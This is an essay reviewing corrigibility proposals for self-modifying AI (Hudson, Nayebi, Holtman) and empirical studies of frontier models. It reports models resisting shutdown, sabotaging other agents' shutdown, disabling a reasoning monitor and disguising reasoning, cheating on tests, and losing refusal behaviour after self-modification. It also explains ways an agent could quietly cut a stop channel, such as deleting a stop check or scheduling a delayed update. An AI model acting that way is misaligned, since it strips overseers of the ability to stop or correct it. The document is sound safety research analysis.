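In the test, the transformed agent builds the wrong successor, the faster one that doesn't read the stop file. With updates rejected, that version is worth 1,001, and the version that reads the file is worth 1,000. The rewards for accepting updates are 1,001 + δ and 1,000 + δ, so the faster version is worth 1 more either way. The agent is still willing to accept any update that reaches it.

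This doesn't contradict the theorem. By Hudson's definition, a goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would persist through proper updates wouldn't change the agent's best actions. An agent with that guarantee would also drop the check, because the check takes time. The definition therefore allows an agent to cut the channel to save a millisecond, though not to avoid updates. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may block shutdown as an unintended side effect.

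In a footnote, Hudson also admits a narrower version of the gap, which is that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent updates when the agent loses nothing by taking them. Designers therefore need to build the channel so that the agent always loses something by disrupting it. In the job-queue example, they would have to make the agent lose more than one job by removing the check. A component outside the agent could do this by blocking any program that lacks the check, but then that component, rather than the agent's goal, would be protecting the channel.

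Hudson suggests a network of channels, which could include several shutdown buttons, code phrases, a time limit and a dead man's switch that shuts the agent down when any other channel breaks. The transformed agent might still cut one channel to protect a task, because it values that action as if it would reject the shutdown that follows. But the agent would accept the shutdown when it came, and the operators would find out about the broken channel.

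The first of Hudson's two additions to the transformation for successors lets the agent reject updates to itself, to every agent it creates, and to every agent those create. Without this option, a successor that obeys its operators might be worth much less by the original goal than one that ignores them, because the operators might change what it does. Adding the option, and again calculating rewards as if the agent used it, removes that difference.

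The agent also receives a penalty for any action that creates an agent operators can't correct, or one that would itself create such agents. The penalty must be larger than the range of possible values, so if values run from 0 to 1,001, it might be 1,100. Building the successor without the check then scores 1,001 − 1,100 = −99 before the bonus, which is worse than doing nothing, while building the one with the check scores 1,000. With this extension the agent passes, and Hudson proves that its descendants keep the property.

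The proof assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. Hudson says in the post that no comprehensive definition of creating an agent exists. In the paper, Hudson suggests penalising any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal, as a stopgap. This would miss the opening example of the stop file, because an agent that deletes two lines from its own script doesn't train a network. Hudson thinks training might teach a system to recognise the whole category, and would rather the system penalised too much than too little.

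The power to reject updates to descendants also creates a practical difficulty, because an update to a distant descendant needs the approval of every ancestor still running. If each of twenty ancestors independently approves 99% of requests, all twenty will approve a given request only about 82% of the time. Hudson describes the physical infrastructure for these vetoes as an engineering challenge, and is open to treating successors as part of the separate problem of keeping AI systems from doing anything irreversible.

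The design also relies on causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses each action for its effects. A reader of the post objected that reinforcement learning adjusts a policy that applies in every situation, so it might produce agents that choose a general policy instead of separate actions. Hudson expects training to usually produce causal reasoning, "at least until an agent can self-modify away". That exception is serious for a system that rewrites itself, because the transformed reward doesn't lower the value of a successor that reasons differently unless the designers include creating one in the list of penalised actions.

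#### What Hudson's experiments found

Hudson tested the basic transformation on small simulated agents that move around a grid. In the first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target. Each tile triggered a shutdown 90% of the time, and the agent could disable each one with a button. Only one tile counted as a designated channel, so the agent was supposed to disable the other and accept a shutdown from the designated one.

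| Training method | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only the designated tile active |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 92% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 8% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 2% |

These percentages are shares of 64 training runs. Because the designated tile sent its signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every request. The agents that couldn't refuse requests learned to disable the designated tile in 62.5% of runs when both tiles were active, and in about 80% when only the designated tile was active. Forcing an agent to obey the channel gave it a reason to disable the channel, and letting it refuse without penalty removed that reason.

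In the second experiment, agents earned a reward for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. Agents trained with the ordinary reward rejected about 95% of updates. Transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98%, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted nearly as many where fruit was plentiful (96%), but only 74% where it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, and their harvest of ripe fruit was also about a third smaller.

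The language-model experiment used 64 programming problems from ImpossibleBench, which can't be solved honestly because their tests contradict their instructions. Hudson told three models to pass the tests by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected the plan. The models could switch off the monitor by writing one line to a settings file. When their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, they switched it off in 73% of cases on average. With a goal modelled on the transformation, they did this in 1% of cases. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, while the rate of cheating stayed at about 90%.

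The models varied widely around these averages. Under the ordinary goal, GLM-5-Turbo switched the monitor off in every case, Kimi-K2.5 in 87.5% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused, in 33%. Nearly all the disguised reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5.

The prompt explains much of the effect, because it included an instruction for the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". Compliance shows that a model can follow this instruction, which is weaker evidence than a model learning the disposition from its rewards. Hudson expects that applying the transformation in training would make it more robust. None of these experiments let an agent build a successor, so they don't test the extension.

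### Ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts obedience into the goal directly. Nayebi gives the agent five objectives in order of importance:

1. Deference. The agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access. It loses points if its action changes the chance that the off-switch works.
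3. Truthfulness. It scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution. It loses points if its action changes what a range of other goals could achieve. One of these is that its own five objectives stay unchanged.
5. The task itself, with a value between −B and B.

The formula for switch access is

$$U_2 = -\left|\, E_{\text{inaction}}[u] - E_{\text{action}}[u] \,\right|$$

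Here $u$ is 1 if the switch works, meaning that the agent ends up off when it waits and the human chooses "off", and 0 otherwise. The first term is the chance that the switch works if the agent does nothing at this step (the inaction baseline), and the second is the chance after the agent's action. If an action lowers the chance from 100% to 60%, then $U_2$ is −0.4.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in descending order. To prevent the task from outweighing the safety objectives, Nayebi requires

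$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty that an action can incur under the caution objective, apart from zero. The weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions if B is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.5, because 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4.

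Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that an optimal agent facing a single decision always waits for approval, leaves the switch as it was, doesn't lie, and otherwise does its task as well as it can. It waits regardless of what the human and the agent each know, so it avoids the cases Garber and colleagues found in which an agent consults people less when they are better informed. It also waits for a human who makes mistakes. The drawback is that someone has to approve every action, and human review already limits how fast AI companies can merge code.

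This proof depends heavily on the size of the smallest penalty. Suppose a rewrite reduced the chance that the switch works by 5 percentage points. With a weight of 7, that lowers the agent's utility by 0.35, while the task objective can improve by as much as 2. The proof excludes such small side effects by assuming that the smallest penalty is 0.5. Where they do occur, Nayebi suggests rounding them up to a minimum size. If that minimum were 0.01, the weight on caution would have to be more than 200 times the weight on the task, and the weights above it would have to rise too.

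#### Learned objectives and long runs

A real system would learn its objectives imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Nayebi shows that, for a single decision, the chance of failure is at most a constant times the combined error from learning and planning. A failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or taking an action that the caution objective penalises. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so if the combined error is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%.

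A self-modifying agent makes many decisions, and one violation now might pay off for a long time afterwards. The theorem for many steps therefore needs the safety margins of a single decision to exceed everything the future could offer:

$$\Delta_j > \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions, on a scale that Nayebi fixes. With the example weights, the sum in brackets is 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so $\gamma$ must be below about 0.0085. A reward one step ahead then counts for less than 1% as much as the same reward now.

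No choice of weights makes the condition hold for a discount factor of 1/9 or more. The smallest margin can't exceed $\alpha_4$, and the bracket is always more than four times $\alpha_4$ because the first three weights are all larger. The design might still work for an agent that plans far ahead, but this theorem doesn't prove that it does.

The bound on failures over $T$ steps also grows very quickly:

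$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon\, C \left(1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the combined error and $C$ depends on the margins. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.005 and the error is one in a million. With the example weights, $C$ is about 6.4. The bound is then 0.13% for two steps and 26% for three, and for four steps it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Since $\gamma$ has to be below 1/9, every extra step makes the bound more than nine times larger. An agent that rewrites itself a thousand times gets no guarantee from it.

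#### Inheritance by rule

Nayebi's agent can launch new agents, and his definition of corrigibility requires each of them to be corrigible too. For the theorem, he simply defines the launching action so that every new agent inherits the five objectives. The agent passes the test because it cannot choose the faster successor that lacks the channel. Someone still has to enforce this rule on a system that can write and run arbitrary programs. If attackers have overwritten the objectives, no general method can decide whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility.

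If the rule failed, the objectives would offer some protection, because the agent would have to propose the new successor and wait, giving its operators a chance to refuse. But the truthfulness objective penalises only false statements, so an agent that doesn't mention the missing stop check isn't penalised. Operators who see a faster program that passes all fifty sample jobs may well approve it. The switch-access objective might not penalise the loss either. If "off" means only that the original agent has halted, the switch still counts as working even though the successor keeps running after it is used.

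The caution objective should penalize changes to the agent's own objectives, but creating a new program with different objectives doesn't change the agent's own. Designers would have to extend both the measure of change and the meaning of "off" to every descendant, which would require a definition of creating an agent, something Hudson also lacks.

### Repairing a broken switch

Under the 2015 definition of corrigibility, an agent should repair safety measures when they break, or at least tell its programmers. Nayebi's switch-access formula works against this because it takes the absolute value of the change in the chance that the switch works, so it penalizes an increase as much as an equal decrease.

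Suppose a storm has broken the switch, and the agent can repair it. If the agent does nothing, the chance that the switch works stays at 0, and so does the penalty. If it repairs the switch, the chance rises to 1, $U_2$ is −1, and with a weight of 7 the agent loses 7. The task can add at most 2, so the agent leaves the switch broken. If the measure covered successors, the agent would also lose 0.63 by building one whose switch works 99% of the time instead of 90%.

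Nayebi makes the penalty symmetrical on purpose. He wants the agent to preserve access to the switch and not to accumulate it, and an agent rewarded for raising the chance of a shutdown might try to bring one about. But the formula for $U_2$ measures whether the switch works, not whether anyone presses it, so it could treat repairs differently without rewarding shutdown. A one-sided version would be

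$$U_2' = -\max\left(0,\; E_{\text{inaction}}[u] - E_{\text{action}}[u]\right)$$

With this change, the second objective penalises only damage. It no longer penalises repair, but it doesn't reward it either, so an agent that could spend the time on its task would still leave the switch broken. The caution objective would need the same change, because it also counts improvements as side effects. Designers could add a reward for repairs, provided the agent couldn't earn it by letting the switch break first.

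Telling the operators is less of a problem. If they repair the switch themselves a few steps after a warning, the agent incurs no penalty, because the formula compares action and inaction afresh at each step and the repair is already under way by then. But for the same reason, delayed damage can also go unpenalized. An agent could install an update that will stop reading the stop file the next day. The switch still works immediately after the installation, so the second objective imposes no penalty then. When the check disappears, there is still no penalty, because it would have disappeared even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The main safeguard is then the operators' approval of the update.

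Hudson's transformation gives the agent no reason to repair the channel either. The agent values each action as if it would reject updates, so it values a working channel no more than a broken one. An agent with Holtman's layer has some reason to protect the layer's key elements, but the five conditions he adopts from Soares and colleagues don't include repair.

| | Holtman | Hudson | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
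| Mechanism | A layer in the utility function balances the value of being corrected | Reward assumes updates are rejected, with a bonus for accepting them | Four safety objectives outrank the task |
| What is proved | The layer works as intended in non-hostile worlds | The goal is corrigible at no cost in performance before an update, and an extension covers successors | Exact corrigibility for one decision, and a bound on failures over several |
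| Main assumptions | A perfect maximiser, a fixed discount factor and no strong attacker | Causal reasoning, a channel that is costly to disrupt, and a known list of forbidden ways to create agents | Enforced inheritance, a smallest penalty, and a discount factor below 1/9 for many steps |
| Faster successor without the channel | Rejected in non-hostile worlds, though the incentive may be weak | Built under the basic version, rejected under the extension if it is on the list | Excluded by rule, so the agent never faces the choice |

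## What tests of current AI systems show

Holtman, Hudson and Nayebi each reason about an agent whose objectives its designers have written down. Today's language models have no such written objectives, so researchers have to send them a stop message to find out how they respond. Other experiments measure how well trained behaviour lasts when a system trains itself, keeps notes or rewrites its code, and how readable its reasoning is. In all of these tests, the researchers kept large parts of the system fixed, so no model could change everything about itself.

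### Whether models accept a stop message

The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the most comprehensive of them, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The researchers gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned each model that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

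An instruction to accept shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers added that it should accept shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that accepting shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that unclear instructions explained most of this. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they rebuilt an earlier version of Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times with each set of instructions.

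| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than any other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down after you have submitted your answers | 100% |

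The 7% looks worse than it is, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. A model failed if it handed in its answers early or looked around before complying. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. Some failures were misunderstandings. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it took silence to be the way to accept a shutdown, so the third set of instructions explains what to do.

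The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over 500 runs. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording had worked less well, including when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the test. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere or in a much larger number of runs. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so as many as 30 of 10,000 such agents might continue after operators told them to stop.

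#### What the instructions explain

Google DeepMind's team concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. A model told both to solve the problems and to let itself be shut down before it can finish has to guess which instruction takes priority. The team sees this as a risk of accidents, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, and accepts that such accidents could be serious once a model runs as an autonomous agent.

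A commenter replied that, as theorists had long predicted, the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task, but that they gave explicit instructions more weight. If so, each new instruction fixes one case and leaves the reasoning in place, and the commenter expected this reasoning to get stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers answered that a model may see that being stopped now would prevent it from finishing a particular task without having learned a general tendency to preserve itself in training. He thought this task-specific reasoning was enough to explain all the results. The commenter thought a model that applied such reasoning to more and more tasks would be just as worrying as one with a general tendency to preserve itself.

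Omohundro's argument supports the commenter on this point. His chess robot resists being unplugged only so that it can win games, so it would have no reason to resist a shutdown after its last game. Similarly, the three models Google DeepMind tested accepted shutdown once they had submitted their answers. The experiments therefore don't refute the argument that goals lead to resistance, but they do show that one clear sentence could outweigh the goal in this setting.

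If a system can modify itself, it matters a lot where that sentence is stored. Many coding agents read their standing instructions from a file that they can edit. If an agent shortened the file and cut the sentence about priority, compliance might fall from the level in the third row of the table to the level in the second, or in the first if it cut the whole passage about shutdown. This could happen without any change to the model's weights. Neither team tested this, because the models could not edit their prompts. Digi24, a Romanian news site, reports in its account of an essay by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall that the models in the shutdown tests did not rewrite their own code, and that an unfinished task can be enough to produce resistance.

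Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake:

- No model in the test would have caused serious harm by continuing.
- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance in Google DeepMind's version.

The third reason is weaker than the others, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 until the researchers told them not to. Thorstad finds that unsurprising in models that had been asked to finish a task. His paper also sets aside whether operators keep their control as the system changes, which is the part of corrigibility that matters most here.

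It is also unclear whether the models treated the shutdown as real. Google DeepMind had a language model classify Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply. In 33% of those runs, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. After an advance warning, Gemini failed to comply in fewer runs, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. A model that suspects a puzzle may behave differently when the shutdown is real, and we can't infer from this test whether it would comply more or less often.

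### When one agent has to stop another

In a system with many agents, operators may rely on one agent to shut down another, or one agent may have access to another's shutdown mechanism. That agent's behaviour then becomes part of the operators' channel to the other. In *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published in September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested 17 models to see whether agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown. According to the Financial Express, they did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

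Ambiguity about which task comes first can't easily explain this result, because there was no task. The researchers asked the agents only to explore their surroundings, as etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports. The rate changed with the conditions:

| Condition | Interference |
|---|---|
| Shutdown harder to reverse | Rose |
| More agents | Rose |
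| Explicit instruction not to interfere | Fell, but not to zero |
| Unfamiliar agent facing shutdown | Fell |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Fell considerably |
| Unrelated task to do | Almost disappeared |
| Task that itself triggers the shutdown | Rose again |

The effect of the unrelated task is hard to reconcile with a strong motive to protect other agents, since such a motive should persist when an agent has other work. Agents with no task except to explore their environment may just be more likely to find the shutdown mechanism and act on it. Most deployed agents have work to do, so they would probably interfere less often than 38.3% of the time. But some deployed agents supervise others, and they encounter shutdowns frequently in that work.

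Two other papers found that models act differently when a second agent is present. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a controlled experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 faced decisions about shutdown. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases when no other agent appeared in the prompt and in 43% when one did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2% and 83%. The four models' responses ranged from full compliance to overriding the shutdown.

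The second paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, reports that models protected another model at rates of up to 99% after learning only that they had dealt with it before. The behaviour was stronger towards cooperative partners but also occurred towards uncooperative ones. The 99% figure doesn't conflict with the 38.3% rate across 17 models, because it is the highest rate in any condition.

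Operators of a self-modifying system have some reason to worry about the condition with familiar agents, because an agent's subagents and successors would usually be familiar to it, and it might have launched many of them. Operators can avoid the problem by sending "stop" to every agent through a component that no agent controls, instead of asking the first agent to pass the message on.

The Financial Express stresses that the experiments were run in controlled environments and don't show that a model could defeat a properly designed shutdown mechanism. The experiments measured what agents did when there was a shutdown mechanism they could access.

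### Whether trained behaviour survives modification

A company can train a model to obey stop messages, but in a self-modifying system this helps only if the effects of the training survive the modifications. The closest evidence is about a different trained behaviour, refusing harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured this behaviour before and after agents changed themselves in several ways.

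One way was self-training, where a model sets itself tasks, tries to solve them and adjusts its own weights according to the results. The researchers tested models from three such systems. One writes and solves coding problems, another invents environments and plans actions in them, and the third learns to use a computer by practising on tasks it has failed. All the models from the first two systems became less safe on standard tests. In a separate run of 200 training steps, measured every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The third system became less safe in most categories. After self-training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

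The training rewarded these models for success at coding, planning or computer use. Nobody trained them to be less safe, but the training did not reward refusal, just as no sample job tested the stop check in the job-queue program.

The results for the coding system are the least informative because its developers started with "base" models, which usually have had little training in refusal, so the system had less of a trained tendency to refuse that it could lose. The decline in the planning and computer-use systems is better evidence because they started from models that had already had further training.

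#### Notes that change behaviour

An agent can also change while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies and reads those strategies before new tasks. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, let it work through a set of software problems for three rounds, and then asked it for harmful code.

| | Before | With accumulated notes |
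|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases with notes, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The notes came from ordinary software work, and nobody planted harmful advice in them. Operators who checked only the weights would have found no change. But this damage should be easy to undo, because the same model refused 99.4% of requests without the notes. To undo similar damage in a model that had trained itself, operators would need to have kept a copy of the old weights.

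An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers gave seven leading models 40 cases they had written in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each including a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business. For example, a customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. If an agent's records showed that its users were happiest when it finished without interruption, it might start to delay obeying "stop" messages, although the study didn't test this.

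In tests, agents that build up a collection of tools created and reused tools with security weaknesses in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from the internet in nearly 93%. A malicious tool could let an outsider send the agent instructions, so the operators might no longer be the only ones in control of it.

None of these tests involved a stop message, so they don't measure how fast obedience to operators would decay. An agent can lose its habit of refusing strangers' harmful requests and still halt whenever its operators ask. It could also become more obedient in general, which would lower its refusal rate and raise its compliance with "stop". The tests do show that a trained disposition can change while a system improves at something else, which suggests that operators should test obedience separately after every round.

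### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the self-modifying agent of the theory. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it accepts a rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
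2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' additions included better editing tools and ways to review their own work.

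The fifth step ensures that every agent in the archive can edit code, however many rewrites separate it from the first, by discarding any that can't. Zhang and colleagues chose this property because an agent without it couldn't continue the process. Operators could add a second requirement at this step, that the agent halts on "stop", but it would be only as reliable as the test used to check it.

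Anything the fifth step doesn't test lacks that protection. In one reported experiment, the system removed markers that the researchers were using to check the agent's tool use.

The archive has another advantage over a single line of successors. If each rewrite independently had a 1% chance of breaking the channel, a line of 80 rewrites would have about a 45% chance of keeping it. In an archive, the best agent might be only ten rewrites away from the first, which would raise the chance to about 90%, and operators could return to an earlier branch if they found that one had failed. The advantage disappears if breaking the channel raises an agent's score, because the system would then pick damaged agents as parents more often.

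The agents ran on a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet during self-modification, and couldn't retrain it. They also couldn't change the outer process, including the archive, the choice of parents and the rule for admission. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox under human oversight. They suggest that later systems might retrain their own models and modify the outer process.

Some later systems have moved in that direction, each changing a different part of itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. Judging agents by their descendants could be useful to operators, because it would expose an agent that obeys "stop" but tends to produce descendants that don't. A test of only the agent's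 own behaviour would miss this problem.

Hyperagents and Gödel Agent go furthest in self-modification. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both make the modification procedure itself editable, so an admission rule inside that procedure could be changed too. The gains the paper mentions for these systems are in task performance, which doesn't show whether an operator's message would still get through.

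### Whether operators can still read the reports

Google DeepMind's team could explain Gemini's behaviour because Gemini wrote out its reasoning before it acted. This text, called a chain of thought, is the most informative report that operators of language models now get. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

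Language models reason in ordinary words, so a person or a second model can check the text for signs of an intention to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that models can't do sufficiently hard tasks without writing down their steps. A model can do easier tasks without writing down its steps, so the text may leave out what matters. Deleting two lines from a program is probably easy enough for a capable model to do without writing down why.

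The same paper proposes measuring legibility and coverage, both of which another language model can score from a written prompt. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text. If the agent with the job queue deleted the stop check and wrote "simplified the loop", its text would be legible but have poor coverage. If it recorded every step in a private shorthand, the text might have complete coverage but almost no legibility.

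A model can score high on both measurements even if it didn't reach its answer through the steps in its text, because the text can contain every step needed without showing how the model got there. Both measurements also assess text produced under ordinary conditions, and incentives can change what a model writes. Some models in Hudson's experiments disguised their reasoning when they knew that a monitor would read it.

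Readable reasoning could disappear through changes that developers make for other reasons. The paper names two: different rewards in reinforcement learning, and new designs in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of words. A self-improving system might make either change to save time, just as the search for faster code deletes the stop check. The loss would be harder to repair than a deleted stop check, which an engineer can restore in a minute by putting two lines back into the program. A model that no longer reasons in words would need to be retrained or replaced by an older version.

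Monitorability may already be declining. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, the company's most advanced public model. A change in training could explain the decrease without the model hiding anything. Operators will notice a gradual loss like this only if they measure each version in the same way, and an inexpensive test that any capable model can run makes this practical.

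*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may need to intervene during training to keep a model's reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it. It also calls for tests of what models can do without written reasoning, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can't catch dangerous behavior that doesn't require writing any. A translator would restore some access, but operators would have to rely on it to preserve the meaning, with no readable original to check the translation against.

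## Whether preserving the channel should be a fixed constraint

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may mean giving up a faster way to train it, just as keeping the stop check costs the job-queue agent about one job in a thousand. Developers can weigh the channel against speed, accuracy and everything else they want from the system. Or they can make its preservation a fixed constraint, a condition that every change has to meet however useful the change would be. The case for a fixed constraint has four premises:

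1. Designers will make mistakes that they can't foresee.
2. Correcting those mistakes takes a working channel.
3. The loss of the channel may be irreversible.
4. An agent that may trade the channel for other goals will eventually do so.

The first three premises make the channel valuable. The fourth is the reason for keeping that value out of the agent's ordinary calculations.

### Mistakes, and whether operators can correct them

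Soares and colleagues start from the first premise. They argue that the more complex a goal is, the less likely programmers are to state it perfectly on the first try, and that a capable system may find solutions that fit the wording but not the intention. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One resulting design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

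Hudson gives three reasons why developers might want to change an agent's goal. They may have specified it badly, for example by rewarding a model for answers that users approve of and so teaching it to flatter them. The agent may have drawn the wrong lesson from its training examples. Or, even if the developers made no mistakes, their own preferences may change, perhaps because the AI helped moral philosophers make progress.

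In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that lead to the best behaviour in training. If one of these functions makes shutting down the best choice in a new situation, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to. The altered function fits the training just as well, but it makes shutdown a worse choice, provided the agent cares enough about the future. Every further state of this kind allows another swap, so most of the functions the agent might have learned favour avoiding shutdown.

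Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He argues that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training. He accepts that AI systems won't always do what people want, but he thinks that is very different from a system causing a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop.

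Thorstad's argument is a good objection to a claim about catastrophe, but the first premise is a much more modest claim. It requires only that some mistakes be worth correcting, and flattering users is such a mistake, however much else the model has learned about people. The argument does affect how much designers should give up to preserve the channel, because a constraint that slows every system down is harder to justify if uncorrected mistakes would usually be mild.

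One objection to the second premise is that the channel can work perfectly and still not help, because the operators may be unable to use it. Hudson concedes several limits of this kind. Society may come to depend on AI systems so heavily that shutting them down would do more harm than letting a harmful system continue. If a system's work is beyond human understanding, nobody can specify the right correction. A system may also do permanent damage before any correction arrives.

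*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes the same point formally. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, because some corrigible policies have a negative expected result for the human and some policies with a positive expected result aren't corrigible.

Operators can also make things worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems have a serious flaw. The operators notice and fix 6 of these but damage 3 sound systems with mistaken corrections, which leaves 17 flawed systems. If they had damaged more than 6, they would have done better without a channel. The second premise is therefore partly a claim about the operators and the reports they get.

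However, the count leaves out the advantage of being able to correct the system later. Operators can use the channel to undo a mistaken correction, and they may understand a flaw next year that they can't understand this year. Without a channel, they couldn't use that understanding to fix the system.

### Irreversible losses and tempting trades

Most losses of a channel would be easy to reverse. For example, operators could restore a deleted stop check. The loss becomes irreversible when the agent can prevent the repair, or when its successors run on machines the operators can't reach or don't know about. The strength of the third premise therefore depends on the system, and it is weak for an agent that runs on one server behind a switch it can't touch.

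It also isn't obvious why losing the channel should rank above other losses. An agent that manages a hospital's power supply could cause deaths, which no later correction would undo. The best reply is that losing the channel makes other mistakes permanent too. If the agent is wrong about which wards need power, the operators can prevent the next death only while they can still change what the agent does.

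This reply supports assigning a high value to the channel, which is weaker than making its preservation a fixed constraint. Suppose an agent's designers value the channel at a million jobs, and a rewrite would save 1 job but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanently cutting the channel. The expected loss is 10 jobs, so the agent should refuse the rewrite. If the rewrite saved 50 jobs, the agent should accept it by the same calculation.

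The fourth premise is that an agent which keeps making this calculation will eventually find a rewrite worth more to it than the channel. If one rewrite in a thousand meets that condition, an agent that considers 5,000 independent rewrites has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. An agent actively searching for gains would probably find one sooner.

Nayebi proves a related result about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. He considers environments with three features: an action that shuts the agent down and earns nothing afterwards, an action that permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward, and states that people consider catastrophic but that earn the agent a positive reward. No single reward function meets all five of the 2015 conditions in every such environment. For example, if the best honest work earns 10 a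 step, tampering earns more than 20 a step from then on, and no ordinary reward for staying correctable can match it.

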